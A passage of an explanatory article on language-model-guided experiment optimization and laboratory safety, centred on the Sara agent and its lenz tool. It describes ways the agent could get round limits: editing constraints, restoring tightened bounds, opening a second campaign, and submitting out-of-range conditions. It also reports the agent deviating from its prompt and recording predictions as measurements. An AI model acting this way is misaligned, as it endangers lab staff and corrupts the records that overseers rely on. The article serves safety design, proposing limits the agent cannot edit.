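Part of that early lead may come from the starting points. Every method that used a language model began with points the model had proposed, while ordinary optimization began with random ones. But LLAMBO and LLAMBO-light also began with the model's points, so a better start cannot explain why LLINBO beat them.

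The prompts also included useful facts about the functions. The prompt for the six-variable function described a nearly flat outer region and a large hole at the centre. A chemist optimizing an unfamiliar reaction could not tell the language model where the best conditions lie.

In another set of tests, the methods tuned the settings of three kinds of regression program, using data from a simulated piston and a simulated robot arm. LLINBO again reached lower prediction errors than the other methods. These tests allowed only five experiments per setting, so they more closely resemble a short laboratory campaign. But they involve no physical hazard, since a bad choice of settings only produces an inaccurate program.

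To study bad advice, the developers also replaced the language model's suggestions with random points from the search space. These points are uninformative, so they test whether the method depends on good suggestions. Every random point is within the ranges, so the experiment does not test how the software handles suggestions like B.

Random suggestions are also a mild test, as they were for LGBO. About 29% of the invented reaction's rectangle is over the heat limit, so unchecked random suggestions under Transient with n = 100 would cause about 1.8 violations on average. A language model that always favoured hot, concentrated conditions would cause about six if its suggestions were also unchecked. A stricter test would use suggestions that are always wrong in the same direction, include some outside the ranges, and count violations separately from regret.

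### The 3D-printing trial

*LLINBO* describes its physical trial as a proof of concept. The trial concerned a common defect in 3D printing: the nozzle can leave thin strings of plastic behind as it moves between parts of an object. The developers printed two separate columns in PETG, a plastic that strings easily, and photographed the gap between them. Software then calculated the percentage of bright pixels in the gap.

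The optimizer could change five settings: the nozzle temperature (from 220 to 260 °C), how far the nozzle lifts when it travels, how far the printer pulls the plastic back beforehand, how far the nozzle continues after finishing an outer wall, and how much plastic the printer holds back at the end of a line. Each print took several hours, so the developers compared only Transient, LLAMBO, LLAMBO-light and ordinary Bayesian optimization, with one campaign of ten prints per method.

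For this trial, Transient used p = 1 − 1/t, so the first choice always came from the language model, the second had a 50% chance of coming from it, and the tenth had a 10% chance. Over ten prints, the language model would make an average of 2.9 choices. Unlike the schedule in the simulations, this one never excludes the language model. Even the hundredth experiment would have a 1% chance of running its suggestion unchecked, so a laboratory could not relax its supervision after the early rounds.

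Transient ended with almost no stringing. Ordinary optimization improved but did less well, while LLAMBO and LLAMBO-light showed no downward trend. With one campaign per method, some of these differences could be due to chance. The toss adds to the variation, because another campaign could have run different settings even with the same suggestions. The prompt for the starting settings also included advice that lower nozzle temperatures reduce oozing and a moderate lift avoids drag, so some of the good start may be due to the people who wrote the prompt.

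The printing trial resembles reaction optimization in that experiments are slow, the budget is small, and the result depends on a few numerical settings whose effects a language model may have learned in training. A chemist could plausibly also benefit from using the language model early and relying more on the surrogate later, although the trial is weak evidence for the size of the benefit.

The limits were much simpler than in chemistry. Each printer setting had its own range, with no declared rule about combinations of settings and no hazard to learn from measurements. If the language model suggested a nozzle temperature of 270 °C, lowering it to 260 °C would satisfy every declared limit. A chemist who used the same schedule for 30 runs of the invented reaction should expect about four runs to come straight from the language model, in addition to any starting points it proposed. Each would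 need a check on heat as well as on the ranges.

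## Sara: an agent that can edit bounds and constraints

In LLINBO, fixed software decides what happens to a language model's suggestions. Sara, by contrast, is an agent, a program in which a language model repeatedly calls software tools and reads their output. One of those tools, an optimizer called lenz, proposes experiments, and Sara decides which ones to run. Brunzema, Tiao and colleagues, at Meta and RWTH Aachen University, introduced Sara and lenz in *Agentic Bayesian Optimization through Surrogate-Augmented Autoresearch*. The paper includes Sara's full instructions and the reference sheet for lenz's commands. Together, these show which limits the software enforces and which depend on Sara following its instructions.

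The Sara paper describes an optimizer's configuration as five items: the surrogate, the acquisition function, the region to search, the objectives and the constraints. An ordinary optimizer changes these only by rules written before the campaign. ChemBOMAS, for example, narrows its search by a fixed procedure. Sara can change everything except the surrogate at any point, using commands in lenz.

### One trial from definition to result

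Suppose a chemist asks Sara to optimize the invented reaction. Sara starts with lenz's `create` command and enters the two ranges (20 to 80 °C and 0.5 to 2.0 mol/L), the yield as the objective, and a limit of 180 °C on the peak temperature. Sara's instructions require it to ask the chemist for any missing range or constraint, and to compare the search space that lenz returns with the intended one. The chemist does not have to approve this setup before the campaign begins.

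The heat limit is awkward to express in this format. The constraints in the reference sheet apply only to measured results, so the chemist cannot enter a rule about the conditions themselves, such as T + 83.3c ≤ 180. Instead, each experiment would have to report its peak temperature, and lenz would have to learn the limit from those reports, even though the chemist could have written it down in advance.

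Sara then picks the first experiment. If the description of the reaction suggests typical conditions, Sara is instructed to favour starting there. Otherwise, Sara asks lenz for about five points spread evenly over the search space. lenz has no fitted surrogate yet, so it chooses these points without accounting for the heat limit. About 29% of the search space is over the limit, so one or two of the five points would probably exceed it.

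Later, Sara can get a candidate with `suggest`, compare it with its own ideas using `score`, and use `predict` to see the expected results and the probability of meeting the constraints. lenz chooses candidates using a logarithmic form of constrained expected improvement. Sara may accept, adjust or ignore a candidate.

Once Sara has chosen a set of conditions, `submit` marks them as pending. Sara starts the experiment with a separate command, reads the result and enters it with `observe`. lenz accepts the result only if the conditions exactly match a pending experiment. This check keeps the records consistent, but it does not test whether the conditions were permitted. Sara then writes down what the result changes, and the next trial begins.

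### The limits in the reference sheet

| Command | What the agent can do with it | Limit in the reference sheet |
|---|---|---|
| `create` | Define the ranges, lists, objectives and constraints | Instructions to ask a human if anything is unclear |
| `suggest` with bounds | Ask for a candidate from a smaller region, once | The region must lie inside the original ranges |
| `set-bounds` | Narrow the search until further notice | The new ranges must lie inside the original ones |
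| `set-acqf` | Change the acquisition function | The name must be one that lenz recognizes |
| `set-objectives` | Change what counts as a good result | None |
| `set-constraints` | Set or change upper and lower limits on measured results | None |
| `submit` | Record the conditions of an experiment | No range check |

The firmest limit on Sara protects the original ranges. If Sara tries to raise the temperature ceiling from 80 to 95 °C with `set-bounds`, lenz returns an error. But lenz compares the new range with the original one, not the current one. If a worrying result leads the chemist to ask for a ceiling of 60 °C, Sara can apply it and later restore 80 °C without an error. A safety limit tightened during the campaign therefore needs protection elsewhere.

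Sara could also get a wider range by opening a second campaign with a ceiling of 95 °C and copying the earlier results into it. `create` takes a file name, so the new campaign could go in a separate file. Sara's instructions are to use a single file, but the reference sheet describes no mechanism to enforce this.

Sara's changes to constraints have no outer boundary. In the earlier example, suggestion A (60 °C and 1.5 mol/L) had an estimated 0.84 probability of meeting the limit. If Sara resets the limit to 190 °C, the probability rises to 0.99, although nobody has learned anything about the reaction. Even SafeOpt would admit A, because the pessimistic bound for A is 188 °C. The true peak is 185 °C, so lenz would classify the run as acceptable, and a chemist who later checked the results against the limit in the file would find no violation.

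### How suggestion B could still run

lenz's own candidates cannot include suggestion B, at 90 °C, if the range ends at 80 °C. In the paper's formal description, Sara too can choose only points inside the search space. The reference sheet, however, mentions no check of this kind on `submit`, and its list of common errors has no entry for conditions outside the ranges. Brunzema and colleagues do not link to lenz's code. They offer the sheet so that others can rebuild the interface, which leaves open whether their own version has an undocumented check.

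Such a check would not protect the equipment anyway, because Sara runs experiments through a separate command. Lenz also accepts conditions and results together after an experiment is over. If it rejected B at that point, the laboratory would already have run B and would only lack a record of it. The program that starts the experiment has to check the conditions before running it.

That program could also apply the heat rule. Otherwise, A depends on Sara's judgement even if the limit in lenz is correct, because Sara could go ahead whether `predict` showed a 16% or a 90% chance of a violation.

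### What Sara did in the tests

Sara could change the ranges and the acquisition function, but in ten runs on a simulated Buchwald–Hartwig reaction it seldom changed either permanently. When given a description of the reaction, it soon stopped asking for general suggestions, requested candidates from chosen regions, and then searched around its best result. Brunzema and colleagues report no case in which Sara submitted conditions outside the ranges or loosened a constraint without being asked, but they were measuring regret and did not look for either error.

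The researchers found that Sara did not always follow its prompt, which tells it to treat each experiment as a separate step of reasoning. It sometimes requested candidates in batches or loops to save time. They conclude that fully enforcing the rule would take limits built into the software. In a laboratory, a batch chosen in advance could include hotter experiments that a first peak of 175 °C should have ruled out.

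In early trials, the agent also occasionally recorded predictions as if they were measurements. Explicitly prohibiting this stopped it in later tests. lenz could not have caught the false entries because the agent supplies both the conditions and the results. A predicted yield recorded as a measurement would distort the search, and a predicted peak temperature would create the same false evidence as the artificial reading that admitted suggestion A to the safe set.

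### From a compute limit to a band

The paper demonstrates constraint editing with an example about training a language model. Sara looked for good values of five settings: learning rate, width, number of layers, dropout (a way to reduce overfitting) and amount of training data. Formulas, rather than real training runs, supplied each trial's prediction error and computing work in PFLOP (10¹⁵ arithmetic operations).

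The user first asked for the lowest error at no more than 500 PFLOP, using about 20 trials. Partway through, after talking to a manager, the user asked for "the whole trade-off" from 200 to 700 PFLOP. Sara made computing work a second objective, replaced the 500-PFLOP limit with the new range, and switched to an acquisition function that rewards better trade-offs between the two objectives. lenz stores each measured quantity separately from its role as an objective or constraint, so every earlier result remained usable.

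The effect is easy to calculate. In the simulation, a model with width d and L layers has 12Ld² parameters, and the computing work is

6 × parameters × training tokens / 10¹⁵

With a width of 512, eight layers and 4.5 billion tokens, this gives about 680 PFLOP. The first request ruled out that trial and the second allowed it.

With the formula, software could also have checked the compute limit before each trial. Instead, lenz learned the limit from results, because the user had told Sara to treat the program as a black box. The largest settings in the declared ranges need about 24,000 PFLOP, or 48 times the original limit, so an early trial could have far exceeded it, though this would have done no harm in the simulation.

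### Who may raise a temperature limit

The edit was legitimate because the user had set the compute limit and clearly asked Sara to change it, and Sara did what the user asked.

Suppose Sara receives a request for the trade-off between yield and peak temperature, up to 220 °C. Sara could use the same commands to make peak temperature an objective and raise the limit from 180 to 220 °C. The high-yield end of the trade-off would lie near the new limit, for example at 80 °C and 1.68 mol/L. The acquisition function would score experiments there highly, although a decomposition might begin well below 220 °C.

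In Brunzema and colleagues' framework, new requirements can come from a human or another agent, and later instructions can override earlier ones. Sara's printed instructions do not tell it to check whether the sender has authority to change a particular limit. Someone authorized to decide which yield is good enough could therefore also raise the heat limit with one sentence.

*Molecular LLM Agents* (2026), a review of language-model agents in chemistry, relates an agent's risk to its authority, the reversibility of its actions and the consequences of a mistake. A user can stop a training run that is using too much computing time and lose only the time already used, but a chemist may be unable to stop a decomposition once it has begun.

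Industrial plants already separate these decisions. The US process-safety rule (eCFR) requires companies to document safe upper and lower limits for variables such as temperature, pressure and composition, and to evaluate the consequences of exceeding those limits in either direction. According to the trade magazine ISHN, the rule's requirements for changes include proper authorization, a stated time period, and informing and training the affected employees. The rule applies to plants that hold large amounts of hazardous chemicals, so it usually wouldn't cover a bench experiment. A laboratory could still require that raising a heat limit be approved by a named person who understands the reason for it.

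### The simulated reaction tests

Brunzema and colleagues tested Sara on four simulated flow reactions, which share the six variables listed earlier. They compared it with Ax, Meta's open-source platform for planning experiments, which uses Bayesian optimization (Meta, 2025). Ax ran with its default settings and received no description of the chemistry. Each method had 40 experiments per run and ten runs per reaction.

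The table gives the median final regret, here the gap in percentage points between the best yield found and the best possible yield.

| Reaction | Best temperature and water share in the formula | Ax | Sara with Claude Opus 4.8 | Sara with GPT 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suzuki–Miyaura | 70 °C, 45% | 1.31 | 0.46 | 0.34 |
| Mizoroki–Heck | 120 °C, 10% | 2.25 | 0.73 | 0.20 |
| Buchwald–Hartwig | 100 °C, 3% | 7.43 | 0.34 | 0.16 |
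| Grignard | 5 °C, 0% | 7.01 | 1.83 | 0.07 |

The best possible yield in the Grignard formula is 80%, so the median regrets correspond to yields of about 73% with Ax and 78% with Sara using Opus. Individual runs varied considerably, with the middle half of the Grignard regrets ranging from 2.4 to 10.5 points for Ax and from 0.7 to 6.2 for Sara. The simplified version of LLAMBO ended 25 to 39 points short of the best possible yield on the four reactions.

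Most of Sara's advantage over Ax seems to come from the written description. Sara improved at about the same rate as Ax when Brunzema and colleagues withheld it. When they gave Sara the description but hid lenz's predictions and suggestions, it still reached similar final yields on the reaction tasks. They attribute this to the tasks' formulas, in which a few variables act largely independently, so the agent could tune them one at a time. On randomly generated functions with strong interactions between variables, Sara did much better with lenz's surrogate than without it. Sara might also need the surrogate more for a real reaction with strong interactions than it did for the four reaction tasks.

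### Water in the Grignard search space

The shared search space is a poor fit for the Grignard reaction. A Grignard reagent is an organic magnesium compound that chemists use to build carbon chains, and it has to stay dry. The description given to Sara specifies anhydrous ether, but the search space allows the solvent to be anywhere from 0 to 100% water. It also includes a pH range of 6 to 13, but pH has no meaning in a mixture without water.

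In a real flask, a high water share would be dangerous. Methylmagnesium bromide, a common Grignard reagent, "Reacts violently with water", according to Thermo Fisher's safety data sheet for *Methylmagnesium bromide, 1M to 1.5 M solution in THF* (2022). NOAA's *METHYL MAGNESIUM BROMIDE IN ETHYL ETHER* adds that the reaction produces flammable methane and may release enough heat to ignite it.

One litre of a typical 35% solution of this reagent in ether releases more than 70 litres of methane at room temperature when it reacts with enough water. Albemarle, a manufacturer, lists the solution's density as about 1.04 g/cm³, so a litre contains about 3 moles of reagent, and each mole releases one mole of methane.

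The temperature range is also hazardous, because the simulation allows 150 °C at pressures as low as 1 bar, while Albemarle reports that the ether boils at about 35 °C at atmospheric pressure. Even under dry conditions, the reaction can be dangerous. The University of Kentucky (2026) warns in its safety guidance that forming a Grignard reagent can be slow to start, but the reaction is then fast and gives off heat. If it runs away, the solvent may boil out of the vessel and catch fire. The university recommends modern ways of starting the reaction over older ones such as adding iodine, the method named in Sara's description.

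These tests used a formula instead of real reactions, and the formula treats water only as something that lowers the yield. An optimizer that tries 50% water gets a poor result and continues. The allowed range includes these hazardous mixtures, so trying one would not count as a leak. Ax starts with five points spread over the whole search space, so it would almost certainly try some wet mixtures.

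Sara would probably be the safer of the two here, since it can read the word "anhydrous" and start without water. But this depends on the agent interpreting that word correctly. Brunzema and colleagues report that in rare cases during early trials the agent ignored such clues, and they addressed this with an instruction, as they did for the false measurements. Fixing the water share at zero before the campaign would protect both optimizers.

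### The case for letting limits change

The Grignard range shows that the first version of a search space can be wrong, which is a good reason to keep it editable. The first version can also be too strict. Suppose new calorimetry shows that the invented reaction releases 120 kJ/mol instead of 150. The peak temperature is then T + 66.7c, and suggestion A would reach only 160 °C after a cooling failure. A laboratory that kept the old rule would needlessly exclude useful experiments.

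A chemist's goals may also change midway through a campaign, for example if a cheaper catalyst comes to matter more than the last two percentage points of yield. Restarting the campaign would waste experiments, and having a specialist reconfigure the software takes time. Sara can make the change from a plain-language request and keep all the data.

These are good reasons to let an agent change how it searches. They also show that somebody must be able to revise a safety limit, but that person doesn't have to do it through the agent. The laboratory can let Sara edit the search settings and store the safety limits where Sara cannot change them.

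Designs for automated laboratories already divide authority in this way. In *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (2026), an agent chooses and interprets measurements within limits approved for the campaign, while separate laboratory software controls the instruments and experimental records. *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (2026) describes a check just before execution that applies machine-readable rules for container volume, stirring speed and the like, and rejects reagent combinations that could react dangerously. A rule against mixing Grignard reagents with water would stop the wet experiments even if the declared range allowed them.

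*Safe-SDL* (2026), a safety framework for such laboratories, notes that researchers recognize many hazards through unwritten experience. When an AI system makes the decisions, the system's design has to supply that knowledge, which is a reason to write these rules into it.

### Dividing the settings in practice

Much of lenz could stay as it is. Sara could still choose candidates, change the acquisition function and narrow the search. The chemist would run `create`, and a separate program would hold its own copy of the ranges and the heat rule. Sara would send each experiment to that program, which would reject A for its peak of 185 °C and B for its temperature of 90 °C. The program would run the permitted experiments and pass the measured results straight to lenz, so Sara could not enter a prediction by mistake.

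The checking program must be the only one with permission to operate the instruments, and Sara's account must not be able to edit its rules. Sara works through a general command line, so hiding individual lenz commands would do little to restrain it. When Brunzema and colleagues removed lenz's surrogate in one test, the agent wrote its own Gaussian process and optimizer in basic Python.

One difficulty is that the same number can be a search setting and a safety limit. The 80 °C ceiling might be the chemist's guess about where good yields lie or might keep the solvent from boiling, so the laboratory has to record the reason for each limit. If 80 °C was a guess and the equipment and solvent are safe up to 100 °C, the checking program can enforce 100 °C while Sara moves the search range freely below it. lenz already distinguishes the original ranges from the current ones, but at present the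 agent sets both.

Constraints on results need the same sorting. A minimum purity may be a business requirement, which the user can change through Sara. The heat limit belongs in the checking program. Sara could still treat peak temperature as an objective and map its trade-off with yield, but only up to 180 °C.

Brunzema and colleagues also mention, as possible future work, training an agent with a reward that penalizes constraint violations. That might make violations rarer, but it would also teach the agent to weigh a violation against a better result, as constrained expected improvement does. The laboratory would therefore still need a limit that no reward can outweigh.

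If the heat limit turns out to be too strict, Sara can present the new calorimetry and ask for a change. A qualified chemist would check the measurement and update the rule from 83.3c to 66.7c, and the program would then accept A. Until then, the campaign can continue with other experiments.

Requests to tighten a limit need no such delay. If Sara reads "anhydrous" and requests a water share of zero, the checking program can apply the restriction at once, because the restriction only removes experiments from the permitted set. A mistaken restriction might exclude the best conditions, and the chemist would have to approve its removal.
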